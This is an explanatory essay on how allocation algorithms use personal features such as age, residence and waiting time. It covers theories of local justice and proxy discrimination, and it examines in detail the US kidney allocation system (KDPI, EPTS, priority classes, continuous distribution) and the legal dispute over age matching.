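# Which personal features allocation algorithms may use: kidneys, school places and welfare

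## What an allocation algorithm reads about a person, and what it does with it

An allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure that uses facts about people to decide who receives a scarce good or a burden. Public bodies use such procedures when a good is scarce and they have decided not to sell it. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) gives the examples of donated organs, help for homeless people and places in elite public schools. The decision not to sell varies from place to place. Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys. Burdens include tax audits and call-ups to the army. The procedure doesn't have to run on a computer, so a clerk who adds up points on a paper form is also running an allocation algorithm.

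A feature is any recorded fact about a person that the algorithm can read, such as age, postcode, blood type or months on a waiting list. A feature is admissible if those in charge allow it to affect the result in a stated role. Institutions usually hold many more features than they admit. The role matters as much as the feature, because the same fact can determine the result or barely affect it, depending on where it enters the procedure.

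### Three kinds of system

Kidneys from deceased donors become available one or two at a time, without warning, and cannot be stored for long. When one arrives, software removes the patients whose bodies could not accept it and ranks the rest, and the kidney is offered down the list until someone accepts it. In the United States, the ranking is based on a points score that combines medical facts, such as tissue match, with non-medical ones, such as time on the list.

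School assignment fills thousands of places at once, and the places differ. Families list the schools they want in order. Each school has priorities, rules that rank some applicants above others, for example because a sister already attends or the family lives nearby. A matching procedure then combines the two sets of rankings. In one common procedure, deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants provisionally and may later replace them with applicants of higher priority.

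Welfare agencies score people to decide whom to investigate and whom to help. A risk score estimates how likely a given outcome is for a person, such as an error in a benefit claim, and officials investigate the claimants with high scores. A homelessness service may use a similar score to decide which households are most vulnerable and offer them housing first. The two scores may be calculated in much the same way, but a high score helps the people scored only in the second case.

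The political theorist Jon Elster, in *Local Justice* (1992), studied how transplant teams, colleges, draft boards and adoption agencies make such decisions. He sorts the tasks into selection, admission and placement, as the economist Alvin Roth (1993) explains in a review of the book. Selection ranks people and hands out the good from the top until it is gone, admission compares each person with a threshold, and placement matches people to units that differ. Kidney allocation is mostly selection, school assignment is mostly placement, and benefit scoring often works as admission, though many real systems combine them. Under selection, anything that raises one candidate's rank lowers another's, while under a pure threshold each person's result is independent of everyone else's.

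### The roles a feature can play

A feature can enter an allocation algorithm in at least six ways.

- As an eligibility rule, it decides who may be considered at all. Some adoption agencies, in Elster's account, exclude anyone over forty.
- As a priority class, it puts one whole group ahead of another. US kidney allocation gives priority to children, with a strict age threshold that Engen and Barletta (2026), in *Reconsidering Age Boundaries in Kidney Transplant Allocation*, contrast with a continuous scale.
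- As points in a score, it adds to or subtracts from a total. Applicants for public housing in Israel got points for their dependents and their present housing, according to Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*.
- As an input to a prediction, it helps to estimate some future outcome, and only the estimate counts. A doctor may use a patient's age and earlier diagnoses to estimate the chance of survival.
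- As a tie-break, it matters only between people whom the other rules leave level. Hu and Primc (2023), in *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation*, examine a proposal to treat responsibility for past drinking in this way when surgeons have one liver and two equal candidates.
- As data held only to test for bias, it has no effect on anyone's place. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* (2023) advises policy makers to monitor how access to transplants is distributed across racial and ethnic groups.

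An invented case shows how much the role can matter. A council runs a day centre, and officials have scored three applicants for need out of 100. Ana has 90, and Ben and Chloe each have 70. Ben lives in the district, while Ana and Chloe live just outside it. The table shows who gets the first place, and who gets a second if one opens up.

| Role given to living in the district | First place | Second place |
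|---|---|---|
| None | Ana | Ben or Chloe, by coin toss |
| Tie-break | Ana | Ben |
| 10 points | Ana | Ben |
| 25 points | Ben | Ana |
| Priority class | Ben | Ana |
| Eligibility rule | Ben | Nobody |

If residence is used only to break ties, it doesn't affect Ana, but Chloe loses the even chance she would have had of the second place. If it is an eligibility rule, it excludes the neediest applicant and leaves a place empty. If it earns points, the result depends on the size of the bonus, and any bonus above 20 puts Ben ahead of Ana. The table has no row for prediction because nobody would set the weight on residence by hand. The designers would choose an outcome to predict, and a statistical model would calculate the weight from past records.

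Tie-breaks can have larger effects, however. Suppose the officials had recorded need only as "high" or "low", with everyone above 60 counting as high. All three applicants would then tie, and the tie-break would give Ben the first place. Such coarse scores are common, and sometimes sensible. The legal scholars Perry and Zarsky (2022), in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, point out that the patients in a single medical priority group can outnumber the available machines. They think using the same medical facts to rank people more finely within the group is impractical and never accurate enough. So anyone who proposes a tie-break as a compromise ought to say how often ties will occur.

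### The grounds for letting a feature count

Need and expected benefit are the two grounds that people most easily confuse. Das separates them by letting w stand for how well off a person is on a single scale. An institution can give the good to whoever has the lowest w beforehand (greatest need), whoever will have the highest w afterwards (best outcome), or whoever's w will rise the most (greatest gain). Suppose there are three patients and one organ. Dora would live 1 year without it and 4 with it, Eli 5 and 12, and Farah 10 and 14. Dora has the greatest need, Farah would have the best outcome, and Eli would gain the most.

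Giving the organ to Eli adds the most years in total, which is the usual argument for greatest gain. Das counters that transplant systems commonly put sicker patients first, even where treating healthier ones earlier might save more life, because people dread a society that would abandon them. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* reports, however, that the bioethicist Govind Persad and colleagues reject the sickest-first rule because it ignores prognosis and favours today's sickest over people who may be worse off later.

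Designers must also define "benefit" before an algorithm can compute it, because the definition affects whether a patient's age or employment counts. Elster, quoted in *Jon Elster und das Problem lokaler Gerechtigkeit* (Pies and Viebranz, 2007), observes that efficiency in kidney allocation usually means choosing the patient least likely to reject the graft. An institution that wanted the most years of life off dialysis would favour the young, and one that wanted the cheapest treatment would favour people able to return to paid work.

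The case for lotteries rests on equal chances. In *Taming Chance*, Elster suggests that an institution might as well draw lots when no reason favours one candidate over another. He cites Augustine's example of a gift that cannot be split between two people equal in need. Lotteries can also give candidates unequal chances. West German medical schools once admitted applicants with a probability proportional to their points, which Elster reads as a compromise between individual need and social usefulness. He also thinks that institutions use lotteries less than they should because they are reluctant to admit that they have no further reasons for choosing: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason."

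Ranking people by time waited has the same appeal as an ordinary queue, and a waiting list saves them from standing in line. Persad and colleagues reject waiting lists too, arguing that they favour the well-off and are open to corruption. Waiting lists can also change how doctors behave. Roth mentions that some had begun to list unborn fetuses for transplants so that the fetuses would build up waiting time before birth, and the rules had to change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which *Lottery or Triage?* (2025) summarises, recommended random allocation over first-come, first-served for patients with similar prognoses. Perry and Zarsky argue instead that a queue is often fairer among roughly equal patients. Both sides would apply the prognosis first and disagree only about what comes after it, so the frequent complaint that lotteries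 ignore medical knowledge has little force here.

Desert features, such as past donation or heavy drinking, count because someone thinks they make a person more or less deserving. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) sets out the usual difficulty with them, which is that luck and choice both go into most of what people do, and often nobody can separate the two. Elster offers a defence that avoids this difficulty. If an institution announces in advance that it will reward some conduct, the rule works as an incentive and is justified by the behaviour it encourages, whatever anyone deserves, though this defence fails for conduct that came before the announcement.

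Priority given to repair past wrongs is also based on the past, but on what others did to the person. In medicine, this can mean extra priority points for disadvantaged patients. *The role of social justice in triage revisited* (2024) warns that a large adjustment may put a patient with a lower chance of survival ahead of one with a higher chance, so that fewer people survive overall. Whether the adjustment is justified therefore depends mostly on its size, as it did with Ben's bonus for living in the district.

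### Why institutions mix the grounds

Elster found hardly any institution that relied on a single principle. "Mixed principles is the virtually exceptionless rule in local justice," he wrote in a later essay, from 1995. The Israeli housing scheme, for example, combined need and chance. It used points to rank applicants by need. Applicants with many points entered a lottery for the best flats, and those with fewer entered a lottery for the less attractive ones.

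Most point systems add scores together. If x is a candidate's score for need and y the score for time waited, the total is *ax* + *by*, where *a* and *b* are chosen weights. This means that a given amount of waiting offsets the same amount of need at every level. Elster gives a counterexample from redundancies. A firm that weighs ability against family need may feel that the step from no children to one should count for more than the step from nine to ten. To reflect that, it has to multiply the scores, using a formula such as *x*^*a* · *y*^(1−*a*), where *a* lies between 0 and 1. A high score for one feature then compensates less for a very low score for the other. Two committees that agree on every admissible feature could therefore still rank people differently if one adds the scores and the other multiplies them.

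Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a reason for the mixing in *Tragic Choices* (1978), a study of how societies decide who will go without something vital. They separate first-order choices, about how much of a good to provide, from second-order choices, about who gets it. According to a Kirkus review from the time, they consider markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom, and find each untenable by itself. Societies therefore combine methods, and change the combination whenever its neglect of some value becomes too painful to ignore. Bobbitt returned to the argument in *Time* during the pandemic, adding that institutions are tempted to hide such choices. He mentioned two hospitals, in New Jersey and Queens, that withdrew their rationing protocols after the public had seen them.

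*Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources* (2023) argues that most philosophers who write on health rationing accept several values at once, and that these values do not always single out a best distribution, so there is sometimes no right mixture for a designer to find. Hoffmaster and Hooker (2013), in *Tragic Choices and Moral Compromise*, go further and call the usual talk of "balancing" equality and efficiency in kidney policy misguided. They want policy makers to compromise openly, both within each policy and over time as one policy replaces another. If they are right, the weights have no correct answer that technical staff could calculate, and those in charge cannot leave the choice to them.

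### Proxies and discrimination

A proxy is a feature that stands in, by design or by accident, for another feature it is correlated with. Many proxies are harmless and some are unavoidable. Nobody can measure welfare directly, so liver programmes use a severity score instead, and homelessness services use a vulnerability score, though Das notes that its validity is in some doubt. Other proxies hide the feature they stand in for. In the 1920s Yale wanted fewer Jewish students but also wanted to avoid the scandal Harvard had faced over a quota. According to Elster, it used two rules that didn't mention religion or race. It refused financial aid to poor applicants, and it sought "geographical diversity", which cut the intake from heavily Jewish New York.

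Yale's intention makes that case easy to judge. Scholars still disagree about what makes a feature a proxy when nobody intended it as one. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes accounts based on statistical dependence, causation and intention, and finds limits in all of them. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, notes that the problem has troubled computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers. The wide definition used here covers all these cases and leaves open which of them are wrong.

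The law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Citizens Advice, a British charity, gives the example of a hotel that turns a guest away for being gay. Under section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people who share a protected trait at a particular disadvantage and the body applying it cannot show that it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Bad intent is not required. US law calls the effect disparate impact.

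The second kind could arise at the day centre without anyone noticing. Suppose that most of the area's Bangladeshi families live, like Ana and Chloe, just over the district boundary. Residence would then be an accidental proxy for ethnicity. Those families would lose an occasional place if residence were a tie-break, but nearly all their places if it were an eligibility rule, so the council would have much more to justify. The council could discover this pattern only by recording applicants' ethnicity, which is a reason to hold such data while keeping it out of the ranking.

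## How the US kidney ranking is built

About 100,000 people in the United States are on the transplant list at any given time, and the vast majority need a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes allocation policy under federal oversight, publishes its ranking rules in full, so anyone can work out which features count and how. OPTN's board ordered a review of the previous rules in 2003, and the current system replaced them in December 2014.

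The software builds a new ranking for every donor. It scores the kidney, sorts the candidates into numbered classes and ranks them by points within each class.

### Scoring the kidney

The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) is a percentile for how likely a kidney is to fail compared with kidneys recovered in an earlier year, so a lower score is better. It depends on eight facts about the donor: age, height, weight, high blood pressure, diabetes, cause of death, creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) and whether the donor's heart had stopped before the recovery. It also used race and hepatitis C until October 2024, when the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) removed them.

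OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI)* (2024) gives a coefficient for each fact and works through a donor aged 52 who had high blood pressure, slightly raised creatinine and a fatal stroke. The terms add up to about 0.54, and e^0.54, or roughly 1.72, is the risk of failure relative to a fixed reference donor. Dividing by 1.34, the figure for the median donor, gives 1.28, so this kidney carries 1.28 times the median risk. That corresponds to a KDPI somewhat above 70%. (The guide prints 46%, which must be a slip, since any kidney riskier than the median scores above 50%.)

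The index predicts only moderately well. Its c-statistic, which measures how well a score separates good outcomes from bad ones, is about 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Outcomes still differ greatly between kidneys that are far apart on the scale. OPTN estimates that 52% of kidneys with a KDPI of 20% work after ten years, compared with 31% of those with a KDPI of 80%.

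### Scoring the candidate

Every adult candidate has an estimated post-transplant survival score (EPTS), which predicts how long the person will live after a transplant. It uses four features: age, diabetes, any earlier organ transplant and years on dialysis, the treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys can't. OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating and Interpreting the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) Score* (2025) gives the formula. Here it is with shorter names for the terms:

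Raw EPTS = 0.047*A* − 0.015*DA* + 0.398*T* − 0.237*DT* + 0.315 ln(*Y* + 1) − 0.099*D* ln(*Y* + 1) + 0.130*N* − 0.348*DN* + 1.262*D*

*A* is the candidate's age minus 25, or zero for anyone younger than 25. *D* is 1 if the candidate has diabetes, *T* is 1 if they have had an earlier transplant, and *N* is 1 if they aren't on dialysis; each is otherwise 0. *Y* is years on dialysis. A lower total means longer expected survival. The coefficients come from a statistical model of how long past recipients lived. Most terms containing *D* are negative because age, dialysis and earlier transplants make less difference to people whose diabetes has already shortened their expected survival.

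OPTN then converts the raw figure into a percentile of the adults on the waiting list. In OPTN's *EPTS Mapping Table* (2025), a score of 20% or less corresponds to a raw figure of up to about 1.520. The table below applies the formula to two of the candidates in the official guide. One is almost 53 and has no diabetes, no earlier transplant and no dialysis so far. The other is 22 and has diabetes, two earlier transplants and nearly seven years on dialysis.

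| Term | Candidate aged 52.9 | Candidate aged 22.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.047 × 27.88 = 1.310 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 1.262 |
| Earlier transplant | 0 | 0.398 − 0.237 = 0.161 |
| Dialysis | 0.130 (not on dialysis) | (0.315 − 0.099) × ln 7.87 = 0.446 |
| Raw EPTS | 1.440 | 1.869 |
| EPTS | 18% | 32% |

Of the two candidates, only the older one gets priority for the best kidneys. Age affects priority only through the prediction, though it dominates the prediction for most older people. Critics have long disputed the use of age. By the same calculation, someone with no diabetes, earlier transplant or dialysis stays in the best fifth until about age 54 and a half. Diabetes lowers that age to just under 40.

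The committee that commissioned the score asked for only four features, to keep it simple and transparent. This reduced accuracy only slightly. OPTN puts the score's c-statistic at 0.69, against about 0.72 for a model with every available predictor. Neither model can reliably predict which of two similar patients will live longer, so OPTN uses the score only to divide candidates into two groups, at the 20% mark, and never to rank them individually.

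### Classes first, then points

People often summarise the system by saying that the best fifth of kidneys goes first to the best fifth of candidates. This leaves out everyone who comes before them. In the policy that OPTN (2024) published for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less, eleven classes precede the first one that mentions EPTS. In order, they contain:

- patients whose immune systems would attack a kidney from practically any donor;
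- people who once donated an organ themselves;
- people who joined the list before they turned 18;
- patients who are running out of ways to receive dialysis;
- patients whose immune systems would attack a kidney from 98% or 99% of donors.

The first and last of these entries are based on the calculated panel reactive antibody (CPRA), the percentage of donors whose tissue a patient's antibodies would attack. Pregnancies, transfusions and earlier transplants can raise it. A patient with a CPRA of 100% may wait years for a compatible kidney, so the policy ranks such patients anywhere in the country ahead of everyone else.

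EPTS does not affect how the other four-fifths of kidneys are allocated. OPTN divides these kidneys into three KDPI bands, with boundaries at 35% and 85%, and keeps a separate class list for each. Children and past donors get no special priority for kidneys in the worst band, above 85%, because doctors would rarely want one for them.

Within a class, points determine the order. Candidates earn them for waiting time, CPRA, a close tissue match, being a child and distance. If two candidates have equal points, the one who registered earlier goes first.

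An adult candidate's waiting time starts when their kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute or lower while they are registered, or when they began dialysis, even if that was years before registration. A patient whose doctor was slow to refer them therefore loses less waiting time than if it were counted from registration, provided the hospital can verify the date dialysis began. Without a verified date, the candidate gets no points for dialysis before registration, and the software treats their EPTS as above 20%.

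Years on dialysis thus have two effects. They add waiting points, which move a candidate up within a class, and they raise the EPTS, which can move the same candidate down a class. If the 52-year-old in the table started dialysis, their EPTS would first dip, because the 0.130 would disappear, and then pass 20% after about nine months. Each further month would then strengthen this person's claim to most kidneys but no longer bring priority for the best ones. A designer who asked only whether dialysis time is an admissible feature would miss these opposing effects.

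Distance also affects the ranking twice. With few exceptions, candidates at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital come before everyone farther away. Within that circle, a candidate whose hospital is *d* nautical miles away also gets 2 − 2*d*/250 points. A year of waiting earns one point, so being registered at the donor hospital rather than at the edge of the circle is worth two years of waiting.

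The policy measures distance to the hospital where the candidate has registered, not to the candidate's home. People who can afford to travel can register at a second hospital and enter a second set of circles. ABC News describes a woman from Phoenix who improved her chances of an intestine transplant this way. The measure is therefore partly an unintended proxy for the means to travel.

### The purposes that the law permits

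Two federal texts limit what OPTN can put into the ranking. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 requires the network to establish "medical criteria" for allocation and to help distribute organs equitably among patients. The Final Rule, a regulation that implements the act, requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgment and to seek to make the best use of donated organs, avoid waste and futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently (42 CFR 121.8). Policies may not depend on where a candidate lives or has registered, except as far as those requirements make it necessary.

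These provisions mostly list permitted purposes, so anyone who wants to add a feature has to connect it with one of them. Britain's Equality Act instead protects named traits and leaves other features open. Suppose an OPTN committee wanted to favour patients who could return to paid work, a version of "benefit" that Elster considered. The committee would struggle to explain how employment is a medical criterion, so no ban on using employment would be needed to stop it. OPTN also has a separate nondiscrimination policy, so the two methods can be used together.

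Each feature in the ranking can be traced to a purpose. EPTS is meant to make the best use of organs, since a kidney that outlives its recipient could have worked for years longer. Priority for patients with a high CPRA is meant to improve access for people whose immune systems make them hard to match, a group the act mentions. In the 2012 proposal for the present system, OPTN also committed to reducing differences in access for racial and ethnic minorities and for children, and it counted both among the groups the act describes.

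The Final Rule forced OPTN to narrow the role of distance in the ranking and give a reason for keeping it. Until March 2021, kidneys went first to patients within local donation areas and regions, whose boundaries followed administrative history more than travel time. OPTN replaced these with the 250-mile circle to bring the policy closer to the rule. It justified still using distance by citing the time, cost and logistics of transport.

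The term "best use" doesn't specify which kind of benefit counts, and the purposes also conflict. A patient with a CPRA of 100% and a short life expectancy ranks high on access and low on best use, and neither text gives a rule for weighing one against the other. A list of purposes can exclude a feature that serves none of them, but it can't determine how much weight an admitted feature should have. OPTN has spent most of the years since 2021 on that question.

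### One score in place of classes

The classes create sharp cutoffs. A candidate with an EPTS of 21% ranks behind all those with 20% for the best kidneys, and patients at a hospital 251 miles away rank behind those at one 249 miles away, however long they have waited. OPTN's planned replacement, continuous distribution, would remove the classes and give every candidate one composite score. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes under five goals.

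| Goal | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Loss of access to dialysis |
| Survival after transplant | Tissue match; matching of EPTS to KDPI |
| Candidate biology | Blood type; CPRA |
| Patient access | Past living donation; childhood; safety net for people who need a kidney after another transplant; qualifying (waiting) time |
| Placement efficiency | Proximity |

Each attribute has a weight and a rating scale that converts a fact about the candidate into a number between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted sum of the ratings, *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*r*₁₀. For proximity, the draft scale gives full credit up to 50 nautical miles, 85% at 250, 25% at 500 and nothing at 5,181. A candidate just outside the old circle would lose only some of the credit for proximity, which is itself only part of the score, and a long wait or a good tissue match could make up for the loss.

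The draft also has "donor modifiers", which change the weights depending on the kidney. For a kidney with a high KDPI, for example, the score could give more weight to proximity and remove the priority for children and past donors. OPTN first chose weights with the help of an exercise in which the public ranked values. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then searched for combinations that met the committee's targets, and the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the network's data, simulated the results.

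OPTN already ranks lung candidates by a single weighted score. In its guide to the score, expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after transplant each carry a weight of 23.6 out of 100, and registration before the age of 18 carries 18.9. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) reports that OPTN's board used an emergency procedure in the spring of 2026 to adjust the lung weights and shorten the distances that organs travel. The changes altered every lung candidate's score. A single weighted score is easier to adjust than a series of ranked classes, so the power to set the weights matters more than it did.

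The kidney project began as a change of form, intended to cause as little disruption as possible. In September 2023 the board also told the committee to reduce the number of kidneys that go unused and the number that go to patients out of sequence. Among the ideas Temple lists in response is an attribute for "likelihood of acceptance". Unlike the other ten attributes, it would depend largely on the habits of the patient's hospital. It might well reduce the number of unused kidneys, but patients would gain or lose rank because of decisions their surgeons had made about other people.

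### Offers out of sequence

The ranking determines who should receive the next offer. The staff of 55 organ procurement organisations, each responsible for one area, recover the organs and make the offers to hospitals. The Final Rule protects surgeons' right to refuse. The first hospital in line has up to an hour to answer, and each later one has 30 minutes once its turn comes. If twenty hospitals in a row used all their time and refused, more than ten hours would pass while the kidney deteriorated on ice. Staff who foresee this sometimes skip down the list to a hospital they expect to accept, a practice OPTN calls allocation out of sequence.

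The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reviewed the practice in 2025 and found a need for more consistency, transparency and safeguards. It then ordered OPTN to pause work on continuous distribution until the problem was resolved, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The order makes sense because a committee can spend years tuning ten weights that have no effect on a kidney allocated outside the list's order.

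A workgroup has since drafted an official definition of an "offer", a fast-track protocol for hard-to-place kidneys and measures to improve compliance. In March, the group was turning to implementation and expected to make recommendations in April (OPTN, 2026). HRSA's May update covers the lung score but doesn't mention restarting work on kidneys. A new kidney score would still need public comment and a board vote, so the 2014 classes and points remain in use in late 2026.

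Skipping patients on the list can be justified, because the Final Rule tells OPTN to avoid wasting organs, and a kidney that goes to the fortieth patient does more good than one that is thrown away. Staff must also record a code giving the reason for passing over patients. But the people who skip ahead choose the code themselves, and it can't show what really drove the choice. The permitted purposes therefore constrain these people less than those who write the ranking. Considerations that no committee approved could still decide who gets the kidney, such as which surgeon answers the phone at night or which hospital has been helpful before.

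No one could say with authority how often this happened, either. The OPTN/SRTR annual report on kidneys for 2024 calls the practice a growing concern, but OPTN/SRTR settled on a definition for counting it only in June 2025, more than ten years after the system began. HRSA now produces compliance reports on all 55 organisations.

OPTN had already tried a more tightly controlled exception. A variance in its 2024 policy let members place organs faster if they followed a public protocol that stated which organs and patients qualified. OPTN tracked the weekly share of transplants that went to children, to women and to non-white patients. A protocol would end automatically if one of these shares fell too far below its usual level, or stayed below it for eight consecutive weeks. Sex and ethnicity did not affect any patient's place, but the network used them to check whether faster placement was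 putting some groups at a disadvantage. The variance was due to expire at the end of 2025.

Hospitals can also keep a patient from getting offers without skipping anyone in the ranking. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some set a patient's donor age limits so that no donor could qualify. The patient stayed on the list but received no offers. OPTN's president announced an end to the practice in March 2026, with safeguards against such limits to follow. Surgeons' ordinary caution about which organs to accept has a similar effect on a larger scale. One large study found a 16-fold difference between transplant centres in how quickly patients got a kidney, partly because some surgeons accept organs that others refuse. The Final Rule restricts the use of a patient's place of registration in the ranking, but the choice of hospital can still matter more than many of the features that earn points.

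## Age in kidney allocation

For adults, age affects the US kidney ranking only as one of the four inputs to EPTS, and EPTS affects the ranking only for the best fifth of kidneys. OPTN gave age this limited role after abandoning two plans that would have given it far more influence.

Before 2014, time on the waiting list mattered most. A 75-year-old could receive a kidney from a 20-year-old donor and would probably die while it still worked well, and a young adult could receive an old donor's kidney, which they would outlive and need to replace. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) lists this mismatch as one of the main faults of the old rules. In 2004, a year into the review, the board asked for a study of ranking patients by how many years of life a transplant would add.

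### Ranking by years gained

Life years from transplant (LYFT) is the number of years a candidate can expect to live with a particular kidney, minus the years the same person can expect without it. Ranking by LYFT applies the greatest-gain rule, under which Eli, with seven years to gain, got the organ ahead of Farah, who would have lived longest. The rule itself doesn't favour the young, but younger patients usually have more years to gain. In a simulation that Robinson and Rosenblat discuss in a public talk on the redesign, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties tripled, and the share going to people over 50 fell by about half. (David Robinson, the speaker, later published a history of the process, *Voices in the Code*, in 2022.)

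OPTN presented the idea at a forum in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke there. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he argued that the plan would punish him for taking good care of himself. A patient with the same disease whose kidneys failed at 40 would have ranked higher. Grawe's daughters had inherited the condition and would face the same penalty.

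Accounts differ on why LYFT failed. Robinson says that the committee dropped it after the Dallas meeting because the simulation had made its effect on older patients so clear. OPTN's timeline shows that LYFT lasted longer, since the network asked for comments on it in September 2008 and debated it again in St Louis in January 2009. OPTN says LYFT was too complex. Because it depended on the kidney as well as the patient, someone could rank near the top for one offer and far down for the next, and hospitals could not keep every patient's tests up to date. Both reasons probably mattered. But the committee recorded only the complexity, which left it free to replace LYFT with a simpler system that still favoured the young, as it then did.

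The committee also tried dividing patients and kidneys into five bands each and matching each band of patients to a band of kidneys. In simulations, patients in some bands waited much longer than those in others, so the committee gave that up too.

### The 2011 age-matching plan

Participants in the St Louis forum suggested age matching as a simpler method, and OPTN published the idea in a concept document in February 2011. Andreoni (2011) describes the steps in *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update*. Software would first estimate how long the kidney was likely to last. If it was among the best 20%, it would be offered first to the 20% of candidates with the longest expected survival. The other 80% of kidneys would be offered first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age, and to everyone else only if none of them accepted. For example, one of these kidneys from a 40-year-old donor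 would be offered first to patients aged 25 to 55. Points would determine the order of candidates within each group.

*Kidney Appendix C*, a set of simulations run for the committee, shows who would have gained. The last column gives the average number of years a transplant added under the old rules.

| Recipient's age | Share of transplants, 2009 rules | Share under the 2011 plan | Years gained per transplant |
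|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 5% | 5% | 12.1 |
| 18–34 | 12% | 18% | 7.0 |
| 35–49 | 27% | 31% | 5.7 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 35% | 3.6 |
| 65 and over | 16% | 11% | 1.9 |

The oldest group would have lost almost a third of its transplants. In practice the loss might have been smaller. According to *Kidney Appendix B*, the committee expected hospitals to respond to such a cut by accepting riskier kidneys for their older patients.

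OPTN received 264 comments on the plan. Transplant professionals liked it more than patients and the general public did, and professional organisations liked it more than patient groups did. Andreoni told the board that people seemed to worry more about whether patients of every age would still get kidneys than about the use of age itself.

In August 2011 the committee learned that age matching might break the Age Discrimination Act, and it withdrew the plan. Sources disagree about who raised the objection. John Friedewald, who chaired the committee by then, told a reporter that it was the Department of Justice, according to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*. OPTN's 2012 proposal mentions only "legal experts". *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson 2013) quotes the committee's November 2011 report to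 the board, which records advice from a representative of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The paper names that department's civil rights office as the objector. The committee's report is better evidence than Friedewald's remark to a journalist a year later, because it was written within months of the advice and HHS wrote the regulations at issue. HHS may have consulted lawyers at Justice, which would explain Friedewald's version.

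The committee lost little by giving way on age matching. Friedewald (2011), in *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update*, compared two simulations for the board. Matching the best fifth of kidneys to the best fifth of candidates, with no age matching, added 6,290 years of life beyond what patients could expect without a transplant. The full 2011 plan, which included age matching, added 5,112. The two figures appear to use different baselines, so they don't prove that age matching did harm, but they gave the committee no reason to defend it.

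The 2012 proposal still matched the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of candidates expected to live longest after a transplant, but it went back to ranking candidates for most other kidneys mainly by waiting time. It drew 225 responses, 121 of them in favour, according to OPTN/UNOS's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013). The rules took effect on 4 December 2014.

Robinson describes the result as acquiescence more than consensus. After LYFT failed, the participants argued about how to add years of life without sharply cutting any group's access, and many gradually accepted a compromise they had helped to make. They hardly discussed geography, however. SRTR later found that the donation area where patients registered affected their chances of a transplant more than their age, education or ethnicity did.

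### When the law lets age stand in for something else

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 prohibits age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as transplant hospitals do. It exempts rules based on reasonable factors other than age, but the Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS) score uses age itself. The Act also allows age limits set by another statute, but the National Organ Transplant Act sets none. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) therefore had to rely on an exception that allows the use of age when it is "a factor necessary to the normal operation" of a programme or to achieving an objective stated in a statute.

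Under HHS regulations, this exception applies only if age reasonably approximates some other characteristic that is impractical to measure directly in each person. The programme must also need to measure or approximate that characteristic, either to achieve a statutory objective or to keep operating without changes that would impair its ability to meet its objectives.

The HHS representative did not object to using age in EPTS, because age stood in for conditions such as heart disease that OPTN's database did not record. Eidelson accepts this provided that OPTN could not easily have collected the missing data. That condition matters more the longer the data are missing. OPTN suggested in 2012 that it might add measures of heart health later, but EPTS still has the same four inputs. If OPTN relies on missing data to justify using age, it should have to explain why the data are still missing.

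It is harder to say whether OPTN needs to predict survival at all. The transplant act requires the network to distribute organs "equitably", which could support longevity matching or rule it out. Eidelson finds a better argument for longevity matching in the Final Rule, which requires the best use of organs and the avoidance of waste. If those are the programme's objectives, giving up longevity matching would arguably impair them. He calls his conclusions tentative, with reason, since a legal reference work he cites lists only eighteen reported cases under the entire Age Discrimination Act.

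The main obstacle to this argument is an example that HHS published with the government-wide regulations in 1979. In it, a medical school rejects applicants aged 35 and over because it wants graduates who will practise for as long as possible. HHS conceded that age might be a reasonable measure of future years in practice and that nobody could easily measure those years directly. It still concluded that the school failed the test, because the school's basic objective was to train competent doctors and it could not use "broad notions of efficiency or cost-benefit analysis" to justify excluding people by age.

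Favouring a young recipient because the kidney will work for 25 years is much like favouring a young medical school applicant who will practise for 40. Eidelson distinguishes the two cases on the ground that the school invented its efficiency objective, whereas OPTN got its objective from the Final Rule. This is a plausible legal distinction, but it depends heavily on who set the objective. HHS issued the Final Rule and also enforces the age regulations against the programmes it funds, so on this reading it could make an age rule lawful by first declaring efficiency to be one of the programme's purposes.

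### Why age matching fell and prediction stood

HHS objected that the 15-year limit was arbitrary, because patients 16 years from the donor's age do not differ clinically from those 14 years away. Eidelson points out that EPTS is arbitrary in the same way. Some patients miss the top fifth by a single birthday, and nobody could show that they differ clinically from the people just ahead of them. EPTS predicts survival better than age alone, but that does not answer the objection. The improvement comes mostly from the other inputs, and the law ought to examine what age itself contributes.

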